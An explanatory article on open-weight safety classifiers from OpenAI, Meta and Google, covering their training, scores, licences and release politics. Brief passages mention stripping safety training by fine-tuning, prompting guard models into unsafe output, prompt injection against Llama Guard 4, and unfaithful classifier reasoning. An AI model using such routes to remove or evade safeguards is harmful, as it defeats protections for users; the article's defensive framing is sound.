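# Open safety classifiers and narrow tool models from developers of closed AI

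## What closed-model developers release and what they keep

Most of the companies that build the strongest AI models keep them on their own servers, so customers can send requests and get answers but can't download the models. Some of these companies also release models that anyone can download for free. Many of these do a single job, such as flagging harmful text, masking personal data, transcribing speech or searching documents. OpenAI and Google decide model by model which to release, though people tend to argue about openness in AI as if a company made one choice for everything it builds.

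### Weights and who holds them

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them slightly, over a huge number of examples, until the model's output is good. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a text model, has about 117 billion weights, and according to OpenAI's help page a model of that size fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Few hobbyists own such a processor, but a small company or a university lab can rent one. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it.

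An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, which is a weaker condition than "open source" suggests. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as open even if the developer keeps the training data and code and the licence forbids some uses. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets outsiders use the model only through an online service, usually through a programming interface (an API). The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, replace the model or switch it off. With gated access, only applicants the developer has approved can use the model.

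A developer that publishes weights gives up nearly all of that control. It cannot recall copies and by default does not see what people do with them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that licence terms forbidding misuse are hard to enforce and easy to ignore. They also note that limits on who may download the weights do not work well, citing Meta's first LLaMA model, in March 2023, whose weights soon spread beyond the people Meta had approved.

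Few organisations can afford to train a large model from nothing. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing bill for Meta's Llama 2 models at around $6 million, at cloud prices of February 2024. So someone who wants a specialised model usually takes an existing one, the base model, and trains it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for the task. This is fine-tuning. It can turn a general text model into a spam filter, and it can just as well remove the refusals that the developer trained in. (Some developers sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a hosted service, and researchers have stripped out safety training that way too.)

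### Who releases what in late 2026

OpenAI's strongest available general model is GPT-6.2 Astra. The company launched it in November 2026 for professional work, along with a related model called Sol for everyday use, as Riley reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (2026). Both are closed. OpenAI also publishes gpt-oss, a pair of general text models released on 5 August 2025, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). Their Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, modification and redistribution, and a short usage policy also applies. OpenAI does not serve gpt-oss through ChatGPT or its API, fine-tune it for customers or help them run it.

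Google likewise keeps the weights of its flagship, Gemini 4, private and publishes a family of smaller general models called Gemma, which Google DeepMind's *Gemma* describes as built from the same technology as Gemini. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presents a version that accepts more than text and runs on a laptop. "Closed-model developer" therefore describes how a company handles its flagship. Both OpenAI and Google release open general models as well as single-purpose tools, which matters for judging the tools because several of them are built on gpt-oss or Gemma.

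Meta made its name in the field by publishing the general models of the Llama series. Its early specialised releases therefore accompanied open general models, while OpenAI's and Google's accompanied closed flagships.

Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models. Its best-known open releases are software, including Petri and Bloom, which test how a model behaves. Petri covers a wide range of behaviour, while Bloom examines one chosen behaviour in depth. In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, so that people across the industry would accept the results as neutral. These tools are useful to safety researchers but do not include a model, so anyone running Petri has to supply both the model to be tested and the model that does the testing.

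In July 2026 these firms had to take public positions on open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traced this to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that came close to the best American systems. An open letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urged the US government not to restrict such models. Anthropic did not sign it. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft signed that day, and OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (2026).

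The signatures are weak evidence about what any firm will release. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Google still depend on the closed business model that Anthropic was left defending alone. Views within OpenAI also differed. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had argued in a post that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape" (quoted in Krywko, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*).

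Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter was also limited in scope. It disputed two claims: that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In *Our position on open-weights models*, published on 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that he thought the reverse at least as likely. He gave biology as the worrying case, because an attacker might need only widely available materials while a defence takes years to roll out. But he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denied ever seeking a ban. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and action against industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Small classifiers without dangerous capabilities fit his description of a public good,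 so Anthropic and the signatories may not disagree much about the releases that matter most here.

### The GPT-2 detector and CLIP

Well before ChatGPT, OpenAI was publishing small tools alongside models it held back. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. With the full model came a detector, a classifier that estimates the probability that GPT-2 wrote a given passage. OpenAI made the detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a text model that Facebook had published earlier that year, on samples of GPT-2's output and of ordinary web pages. In April 2026 a working copy was still available on OpenAI's page at Hugging Face, a site where developers share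 models.

OpenAI put the detection rate at about 95% and warned that this was too low to use the detector on its own. The warning makes sense given the arithmetic, which is the same for every classifier that looks for something rare.

A safety classifier, or guard model, labels content as allowed or not allowed under a policy, which is a set of written rules or a list of harm categories. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 messages a forum receives break its rules. If the classifier flags 60 messages and 40 of them are real violations, the other 20 are false alarms.

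- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 40/60, or about 0.67.
- Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags: 40/50, or 0.80.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or about 0.73.

F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A classifier that flags all 1,000 messages has perfect recall and a precision of 0.05. The ordinary average of those is 0.53, while F1 is about 0.10. Plain accuracy is misleading in the opposite direction, because a classifier that flags nothing labels 950 of the 1,000 messages correctly.

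Precision also depends on how common violations are. The classifier in the example wrongly flags 20 of 950 harmless messages, about 2%. On a forum with only 5 violations per 1,000 messages, the same classifier would catch 4 of them and raise about 21 false alarms. Recall would still be 0.80, but precision would drop to 0.16. Similarly, a detector that catches 95% of GPT-2's text can still be wrong about most of the text it flags on a site where hardly anyone uses GPT-2. Comparing precision or F1 figures from two different test sets therefore requires checking how much harmful material each set contains.

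In January 2021 OpenAI made a similar split in its image work. It announced DALL·E, which generated pictures from written descriptions, and kept the model closed. On the same day it published CLIP, which matches images with text but does not generate images. One of CLIP's two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. OpenAI trained both to produce similar lists for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar lists for mismatched pairs. To classify a photograph, a user writes candidate labels, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and picks the label whose list is closest to the photograph's. The user can change the labels without further training.

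### Two senses of "narrow"

The GPT-2 detector and CLIP are narrow in a stronger sense than some of OpenAI's later tools, because their design limits each to one kind of output, such as a label or a list of numbers. A language model's final layer scores every possible next fragment of text, and a program produces sentences by picking a fragment, adding it to the text and running the model again. The GPT-2 detector's final layer has only two outputs, one for "human" and one for "GPT-2", so no prompt can make it write a paragraph.

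gpt-oss-safeguard is a classifier that applies whatever policy the user supplies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes it as gpt-oss with further training, and OpenAI's help page adds that it has the same architecture and takes the same chat format. The model is narrow because OpenAI intended it for one task, but it still writes text and can attempt the general tasks of its base model. OpenAI recommends the ordinary gpt-oss models for chat and other general work, but nothing in the weights enforces this.

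Narrowness built into a model's design is harder to undo, but people can still get around it once the weights are public. Someone can replace a classifier's last layer and retrain it. This recovers roughly the base model, so it matters a great deal whether the base model was already public, as RoBERTa was. People can also build a narrow model into a broader system. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, used CLIP's text encoder to steer what it drew, although CLIP could not generate images by itself.

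A model can be as narrow as a spam filter and still be dangerous if its only job is to help design proteins or find security holes in software.

### Benefits kept, risks avoided

Whether these releases are a good compromise depends on which benefits of openness remain when a company publishes a tool but keeps its flagship model closed, and which risks the company avoids by publishing only the tool. Kapoor and colleagues credit open models with letting more people decide what model behaviour is acceptable, speeding up innovation and science, and improving transparency and competition. It is not obvious that an open text filter does much for all of these.

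The standard measure of the risks is marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues define as the extent to which open models raise the risk to society from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or existing technologies, such as web search, already make possible. A model that can provide facts about a pathogen adds little marginal risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open models: naming the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources; describing the risk that exists without open models; describing the defences that exist without them; gathering evidence of what open models add; assessing how easily defences could adapt; and stating the remaining assumptions and uncertainties. Of seven earlier misuse studies checked against these steps, six were incomplete.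 The paper's own preliminary analyses rated the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws. They rated it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because a person with no special skill could run a fine-tuned image model on a phone or laptop and no good defence was in sight. The six steps have held up better than the cybersecurity finding, which dates from February 2024 and rests partly on a lack of known attacks at that time. That finding should not be applied to the far stronger models of late 2026.

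The marginal risk of a release depends largely on the baseline. gpt-oss-safeguard added little general capability to what was already available, since OpenAI had published gpt-oss under the same licence twelve weeks earlier. But if OpenAI had kept gpt-oss closed and the alternative was to offer the classifier only as a hosted service, releasing it for download would have made a capable general text model publicly available. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with either the status quo or a hypothetical restricted release, and ask analysts to state which they are using. They also concede that marginal risk is not enough to settle a release decision, because the framework provides no way to weigh the risks of publishing a model against the benefits, or against the downsides of withholding it.

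## Llama Guard and ShieldGemma: classifiers trained on a set list of harms

In December 2023 Meta published Llama Guard, a version of its Llama 2 text model fine-tuned to judge whether messages to and from a chatbot are safe. Google followed in July 2024 with ShieldGemma, which it made from Gemma in much the same way. Each developer chose a list of harms and trained its model on examples of them. Users can edit the list, but the models work best on the categories they were trained on.

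Before Llama Guard, a company that wanted to filter a chatbot's conversations could use a hosted service such as Google's Perspective API or OpenAI's moderation API. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) criticized these services on four grounds. The services did not distinguish between what a user asks and what a chatbot answers, and each enforced one fixed policy. Customers could not fine-tune the models because they did not have the weights. The services also used small models that were less capable than newer, larger ones.

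### How a text model gives a verdict

To turn a language model into a classifier, a developer phrases the question so that the first token, or fragment of text, in the answer is the verdict, then fine-tunes the model on examples in that form. Without this fine-tuning, the Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights produced only malformed answers when Inan and colleagues asked it the same kind of question.

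Llama Guard's prompt has four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, a numbered list of harm categories, the conversation, and the required format of the answer. The model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a second line with the codes of the violated categories. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard labels the user's question "safe" and the chatbot's reply "unsafe", with the code O3 for criminal planning. The same weights classify both kinds of message, and only the wording of the instruction changes.

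Because "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, the probability of "unsafe" as the first token serves as a score between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it. The operator can score a single harm by listing only that category in the prompt.

ShieldGemma handles one harm per prompt. The prompt quotes a rule, such as a ban on hate speech, gives the message, and asks whether the message violates the rule, with an answer that must start with "Yes" or "No". Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, compute the score as

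$$\text{score}=\frac{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T)+\alpha}{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T)+\exp(LL(\text{No})/T)+2\alpha}$$

Here $LL(\text{Yes})$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "Yes", so $\exp(LL(\text{Yes}))$ is that probability. The published results use the settings $T=1$ and $\alpha=0$, which reduce the formula to the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

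Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.60, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. The score is 0.30/0.90, or about 0.33. A forum for adults with a threshold of 0.5 would let the message through, but a homework helper for children with a threshold of 0.25 would block it. Raising $T$ to 2 moves the score to about 0.41, and setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 (with $T$ back at 1) moves it to about 0.36. Raising either one pulls scores towards 0.5, so an operator who does this has to choose a new threshold.

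To get an overall verdict, the operator runs ShieldGemma once per harm and takes the highest score. Checking six harms takes six runs, whereas Llama Guard can check its whole list in one. But ShieldGemma gives a separate score for each harm, so the operator can be stricter about sexual content than about insults, for example.

Both models are intended only for classification, but they can still generate other text. Zeng and colleagues warn that ShieldGemma will respond to any text and may produce unsafe content if someone chats with it, because Google gave it no further safety training for conversation. Llama Guard has the same weakness. Inan and colleagues hired outside testers to attack it, who found no risks beyond those of Llama 2, the model it is built on, which Meta had already published.

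### The training examples

To train Llama Guard, Meta began with a dataset of conversations about harmlessness that Anthropic had released. It kept only the first human message of each conversation and had an internal Llama model write replies, some cooperative and some refusals. Meta's red team, the staff who attack the company's own models to find weaknesses, labelled every message and reply, producing 13,997 pairs. Meta held back a quarter of the pairs for testing and trained the model on the other 10,500 or so. Training took only 500 steps, or roughly one pass through the examples, on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

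The categories vary widely in size. Of the 6,769 unsafe messages, 3,915 concern criminal planning, 166 concern guns and illegal weapons, and 89 concern suicide and self-harm. Llama Guard's test score for self-harm is therefore based on about 22 messages, a random quarter of the 89.

Inan and colleagues also altered the training examples so that the model would follow the list in the prompt. In some examples they deleted categories that the message did not violate. In others they deleted every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model would not memorise which number meant which harm. As a result, an operator can drop a category by leaving it out of the prompt.

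Google relied much more on machine-written text. Its process for the first ShieldGemma went as follows.

1. A language model (Gemini, unless the paper names another) listed topics and types of text, such as emails and tweets, for four harms: hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexual content. A model then wrote 50,000 user messages and 50,000 pairs of message and reply from combinations of these. One combination of chefs, stereotypes and hate speech yielded a request for a report on how hot-headed head chefs are.
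2. A second model criticised batches of these examples, and a third wrote 20,000 more that were harder or more varied. With 14,000 examples from another Anthropic dataset, the total came to 134,000.
3. Google cut this to 15,000. It grouped similar examples and favoured those to which an earlier Gemma model gave a violation probability near 0.5. These are the cases from which a classifier has most to learn. It kept some confident cases as well, in case the confidence was misplaced.
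4. Three people labelled each example, and the majority decided.
5. To make the classifier treat groups alike, a model swapped identity terms, for example one nationality for another, and Google kept the original label. People then removed swaps that made no sense.

Google trained ShieldGemma on 10,500 of the 15,000 examples, to match the size of Llama Guard's training set, and tested it on the other 4,500. Google relied heavily on Gemini, a closed model, to build this open classifier. Google and Meta both built their classifiers using data from Anthropic, which does not publish Claude's weights.

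### The developers' original scores

Both papers mainly report the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at different thresholds. A perfect classifier has an area of 1, and random guessing has an area equal to the share of violations in the test set. The area measures the quality of a classifier's scores without requiring a choice of threshold.

The table gives the developers' results on two public test sets. One contains 1,680 texts that OpenAI released for testing moderation tools. The other, ToxicChat, contains about 10,000 messages from real chatbot users.

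| Classifier | OpenAI's moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.787 | 0.532 |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Llama Guard | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.887 | 0.778 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.907 | 0.782 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.886 | 0.811 |

Google's claimed 10.8% improvement over Llama Guard is the difference, in percentage points, between Llama Guard's average score and that of the 9B ShieldGemma model. Most of that difference comes from the ToxicChat benchmark. The 27B model beat the 2B model by less than two points on average, a surprisingly small gain. This matters to anyone who has to run a filter on every message, because smaller models need less compute.

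Llama Guard did much better on Meta's own test set, scoring 0.945 on users' messages and 0.953 on replies. But nearly half the messages in that set are unsafe, so random guessing would score about 0.48, while only about 7% of ToxicChat messages are toxic. OpenAI's API scored 0.764 on Meta's set, but this comparison is also uneven because the API had no categories for guns or drugs and scored below 0.1 on both.

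ShieldGemma's advantage has a similar problem. For models that produce scores, Zeng and colleagues report F1 at the best possible threshold, which they could find only by using the test answers. Models that output only yes or no have no threshold to adjust, so they get a single fixed result. WildGuard, an open classifier from outside both companies, is one of these, yet it reached an F1 of 0.708 on ToxicChat, ahead of ShieldGemma 2B (0.704) and 9B (0.694). Zeng and colleagues nevertheless write that every ShieldGemma model beat every rival. Llama Guard 2, Meta's next version, got only 0.471.

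The Llama Guard paper's more lasting finding is that users can adapt the model to a different list of harms. On OpenAI's test set, the model scored 0.837 with its own categories in the prompt and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding descriptions and two to four examples for each of OpenAI's categories raised the score to 0.872, higher than that of OpenAI's own API. When fine-tuned on ToxicChat, Llama Guard needed only a fifth of the training data to match a plain Llama 2 model that had used all of it. OpenAI later built gpt-oss-safeguard around policies that users write themselves. The Llama Guard paper's scores are now out of date, and outside researchers have since run their own comparisons.

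### Later Llama Guards and the MLCommons categories

The first Llama Guard had six harm categories, which Meta wrote as a sample. From the second version on, Meta used a list from MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains shared benchmarks for machine learning.

| Model | Year | Made from | Weights | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | Llama 2 | 7B | text |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2024 | Llama 3 | 8B | text |
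| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B, 8B, 11B | text; the 11B version also takes an image |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 12B | text with one or more images |
| ShieldGemma | 2024 | Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | text |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 2025 | Gemma 3 | 4B | single images |

Llama Guard's current list covers violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content and elections. Meta added a fourteenth category for attempts to abuse a code interpreter, which lets a chatbot run programs.

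Some of these categories include content that not everyone considers harmful. "Specialised advice" covers medical, legal and financial advice, so the classifier would constantly flag a clinic's chatbot unless the clinic removed that category from the prompt. Defamation requires a statement to be verifiably false, and the elections category covers wrong information about how and when to vote. A classifier with no access to current facts can't reliably judge either. Meta acknowledges this in its model card for Llama Guard 4, reproduced on Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page, and recommends more complex systems where these harms are a major concern.

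Llama Guard 3 extended the method to eight languages, and its card describes the same first-token score (Microsoft, *Llama Guard 3 8B*). Meta also made a version with 1 billion weights, then shrank it further for phones by removing some weights and storing the rest at lower numerical precision (Hugging Face, *Llama Guard 3 1B INT4*).

Meta released Llama Guard 4 on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA (2025). Meta made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. Many of Scout's layers contain one shared block of weights that processes every token, sixteen "routed" blocks, and a small router that chooses which routed blocks to use for each token. Meta kept the shared blocks and deleted the routed blocks and routers, which reduced the model from about 109 billion weights to 12 billion, small enough to fit on a single graphics processor. Without further general training, Meta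 then fine-tuned the model on the Llama Guard 3 data plus new multilingual and multi-image examples, with about three text examples for every one that contained images.

The results on Meta's own tests are modest. The figures below are for judging chatbots' replies, and the last column gives the change in F1 from Llama Guard 3, in percentage points.

| Test | Recall | Harmless items wrongly flagged | F1 | Change in F1 |
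|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% | +8 |
| Seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% | 0 |
| One image | 41% | 9% | 38% | +8 |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | 52% | +17 |

In English the classifier had a recall of 69%, so it missed nearly a third of violations. The card gives no precision, but that recall and an F1 of 61% imply about 55%, meaning that only slightly more than half of the flags were correct. (This is approximate, since Meta averaged the figures over categories.) For single images, the same calculation gives a precision of about 35%. The card omits rival models on the grounds that they follow different policies. These figures also can't be compared with the first Llama Guard's 0.945, which comes from a different test set and uses a different measure.

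An operator can filter users' messages, the chatbot's replies, or both. Filtering messages stops harmful requests before they reach the chatbot. Filtering replies lets the chatbot try to answer a harmful request safely, and the user sees a block only if it fails. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering messages reduced violations more than filtering replies did, but it also produced more refusals.

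According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4 judges an image only together with its accompanying text and expects that text to be in English. It also does not support AI-generated images, which is a large gap for a filter in 2026.

Llama Guard 4 is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text to change what a model does. Meta recommends a separate tool, Prompt Guard 2, to detect such attacks. Its two versions have 86 million and 22 million weights, making them hundreds of times smaller than Llama Guard 4. Meta built Prompt Guard 2 from DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that reads text but does not write it, and it outputs only scores for "benign" and "malicious". Like the GPT-2 detector, it is therefore narrow by construction. It looks for attempts to manipulate a model, not for harmful topics, so Llama Guard is needed to catch a plainly worded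 request for bomb instructions.

### ShieldGemma 2 and images

Google's second version does one of the jobs that Llama Guard 4 does not. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) presents a classifier with 4 billion weights that judges a single image, either a photograph or the output of an image generator. It covers sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence or gore. The user puts one policy in the prompt and gets a "Yes" or "No" score, calculated with the same formula as before.

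Google generated about 10,000 training images per policy with Imagen, its own image generator. It took real images from an in-house collection of about 10 billion captioned pictures. A text classifier scored the captions of a large sample, and Google randomly chose 120,000 of the pictures with a violation probability above 0.1. Google also wrote image prompts that the first ShieldGemma misclassified, as measured against a much larger judge based on Gemini, and made training images from them. Without these borderline cases, F1 fell by between two and three points for dangerous content and violence.

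Gemini also labeled the training data, whereas three human raters had labeled each example for the first ShieldGemma. This form of distillation is cheap and lets Google add a policy quickly, but the small model will tend to learn Gemini's mistakes.

On Google's internal test, the classifier reached an F1 of 88.6% for sexual content, 93.7% for dangerous content and 85.0% for violence. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, given the same policies, scored 80.3%, 91.0% and 57.3%. GPT-4o mini caught every violation of the violence policy, but only 40% of its flags were correct. Google produced the test images with its own pipeline, so a test set from outside Google is more informative.

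For that, Google used UnsafeBench, a public collection of images, and relabelled the relevant ones under its own policies. F1 for sexual content dropped to 64.2%, still the highest of the models compared. Relabelling changed so many labels from unsafe to safe that few violations remained in the other two categories, so for those the paper mainly reports how often each model correctly classified harmless images as safe. People labelling the same image under different policies often gave different answers, so no classifier could match both sets of labels.

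ShieldGemma 2 does not cover harmless pictures made harmful by the words printed on them, or conversations that mix text and images. It accepts policies beyond the three Google trained it on.

### Licence terms

Neither Llama Guard nor ShieldGemma is open source in the strict sense. ShieldGemma falls under Google's Gemma Terms of Use, which allow commercial use, modification and redistribution. Anyone who redistributes the model must also pass on Google's list of prohibited uses, and Google reserves the right to restrict use that it believes breaks the terms. The terms count a model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly as a derivative of Gemma, so they might also cover a filter that a company trained on ShieldGemma's verdicts.

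Meta's licences also allow commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for permission. Developers must display a "Built with Llama" label and start the names of derived models with "Llama", as The Decoder reported of Llama 4.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also gives people domiciled in the European Union, and companies whose principal place of business is there, no rights to "any multimodal models included in Llama 4". End users of products that contain such a model are exempt. Meta's FAQ for developers adds that someone who lives in the EU but works for a company based elsewhere may use Llama's multimodal models for that work, but not for private projects. According to The Decoder, Meta attributed the exclusion to "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU's AI Act.

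The exclusion very probably applies to Llama Guard 4, although the clause does not name it. The model is multimodal, Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, and NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* lists it under the Llama 4 community licence. If it does apply, a company in Lyon has no right to download Meta's newest safety filter to protect its own chatbot, although it may use a product that someone else has built with the filter. The exclusion does not affect the text-only Llama Guard 3 models, but they are older and cannot process images.

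### Successors, and Meta's turn to closed flagships

Llama Guard 4 still seems to be the newest Llama Guard model. Meta called it "our latest safeguard model" in March 2026. In August, the menu on Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page listed "Llama Protections" under safety, but no classifier with the Muse name, which Meta now uses for its general models. Google does not appear to have followed ShieldGemma 2 with a version built on Gemma 4, although the evidence for this is thinner. Other developers have continued to release classifiers. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* announces an open-weight, 3-billion-parameter classifier for text and images.

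Meta has changed course twice on releasing its general models openly. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the current Llama models would stay available, which left open whether there would be new ones. On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights distilled from Muse, under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

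On 15 October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, a much larger model with 816 billion weights and a new licence that lets many developers use it for free (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights are open, but the announcement mentions no accompanying classifier. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company is keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. Meta is now in roughly the same position as OpenAI and Google, with a closed flagship and weaker open models.

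This does not affect the copies of Llama Guard that people already have. Meta designed version 4 to work with Llama 4, but it can classify text from any chatbot. Someone who runs Muse Glimmer can put Llama Guard 4 in front of it today.

Maintenance is the bigger worry because a classifier's information about elections and public figures goes out of date, attackers find new tricks, and other software may not support it. For example, Mozilla.ai's toolkit for guard models supports Llama Guard 3 but deliberately leaves out version 4, whose image-handling software is different, according to the toolkit's *Llama Guard* page.

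If Meta does not build a Llama Guard 5, someone else could build one from Muse Glimmer, whose licence permits it. Llama Guard's training run was small enough for a university lab. But producing the labelled examples would take substantial work, and Muse Glimmer's 30 billion weights are a lot for a filter that has to check every message.

Meta would have to be careful about which model it builds a classifier from. Llama Guard 4 was pruned from Llama 4 Scout, which was already public. If Meta pruned Muse Wonder in the same way and published the result, it would release part of its closed flagship, and the finding that the first Llama Guard added no risks beyond its public base would no longer apply. Google avoids this problem by fine-tuning a Gemma model that anyone can already download. It uses Gemini only to write examples and labels, so Gemini's weights never leave the company.

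## gpt-oss-safeguard: a classifier that reads the user's own policy

Like Google, OpenAI built its open classifier from a general model that anyone could already download. On 29 October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a further-trained version of gpt-oss, as a research preview in two sizes. The 120B model is the same size as gpt-oss-120b and uses about 5.1 billion of its weights for each token, according to its Hugging Face page. The 20B model has 21 billion weights and uses 3.6 billion per token. Both handle only text. They come under the Apache 2.0 licence and the gpt-oss usage policy, so very large companies don't need the special permission they need for Llama Guard.

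The policy that a user gives gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't have to be about safety, unlike the harm lists of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma.

### Writing a policy for a game forum

Each time gpt-oss-safeguard runs, it receives a written policy along with the message, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier is never given the policy it enforces. People label thousands of messages under the policy, and the classifier learns whatever patterns separate the safe ones from the unsafe ones. If the policy changes, someone has to retrain the classifier.

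One use OpenAI suggests is a video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. The tutorial *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard* recommends a policy made up of definitions, a list of what breaks the rule, a list of what doesn't, and four to six labelled examples. A shortened version for the forum might read:

> Definitions: A cheat is a program or exploited bug that gives a player an unfair advantage over other people.
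>
> Violates (1): Offering, selling or asking for a cheat, or explaining how to use one.
>
> Safe (0): Reporting a cheater, complaining about cheating, or discussing cheat codes for single-player games.
>
> Examples: "Selling a wallhack, message me" is 1. "Lost to an aimbot again" is 0.

The forum puts this policy in the system message, the part of the prompt reserved for the operator's instructions, and the post in the user's message. Suppose someone writes, "Who sold that aimbot in last night's final? I want to report them." (An aimbot is a program that aims for the player.) The model might reason that the post looks like a request for a cheat because it asks about someone selling one, but that the writer wants to report the seller and the policy lists reports as safe, so the label is 0. A classifier trained on examples could also label this post correctly if enough of its examples mentioned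 cheats for innocent reasons.

A second post reads, "Crouch by the crates on the harbour map and you can shoot through the wall." The model labels it 1 because the definition covers exploited bugs. The moderators think the post is an ordinary tip. They read the model's reasoning, see that their definition is too broad, and narrow it to bugs the game's developer has banned. The model applies the new definition from the next post onwards, without any training.

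The drawback is that the model outputs only a label. Mozilla.ai's toolkit for guard models records "VIOLATION" or "SAFE" and leaves the score blank because the model doesn't produce a calibrated probability, according to the toolkit's *gpt oss safeguard* page. To become stricter, a forum using the toolkit therefore has to reword its policy, whereas with ShieldGemma it could lower a threshold.

According to the tutorial, the model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early testing favoured 400 to 600, or roughly 300 to 450 English words. Large platforms have much longer rules. For example, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. A platform with rules this long would have to condense them or split them across several runs.

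However, condensing a policy can make a model's judgments less accurate. Majumdar and colleagues gave general models (not gpt-oss-safeguard) different amounts of policy text and had them judge Bluesky posts that the researchers had labelled by hand. Adding detailed enforcement rules to the bare definitions roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. But when the researchers asked two of the models to cite the rules behind their decisions, each cited only about half of the 177 rules. A platform probably has to test different lengths to find the right one.

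### Training and Safety Reasoner

gpt-oss-safeguard is an open version of an approach that OpenAI first developed for its own use, in a tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement: the model attempted to label content under a policy, and it earned a reward when its label matched the correct judgment of a human expert. Over many attempts, training of this kind strengthens the sort of reasoning that leads to correct labels. Nobody has to write out the ideal reasoning for each case.

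OpenAI put no direct training pressure on gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning text. The technical report released with the models, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), warns that this text can include hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. The reasoning helps a moderator find a badly worded rule, but it isn't a reliable account of why a post was removed. A platform that pasted it into a notice to the user could cite a rule that doesn't exist.

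With Safety Reasoner, OpenAI can change its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a product with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns how people use it. For OpenAI's image generator and the video generator Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. In some launches before October 2025, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total compute, though OpenAI did not publish an average.

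Running a reasoning model on all content would take even more compute, so OpenAI uses two stages for subjects such as biology and self-harm. A small, fast classifier picks out content that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner examines only that content.

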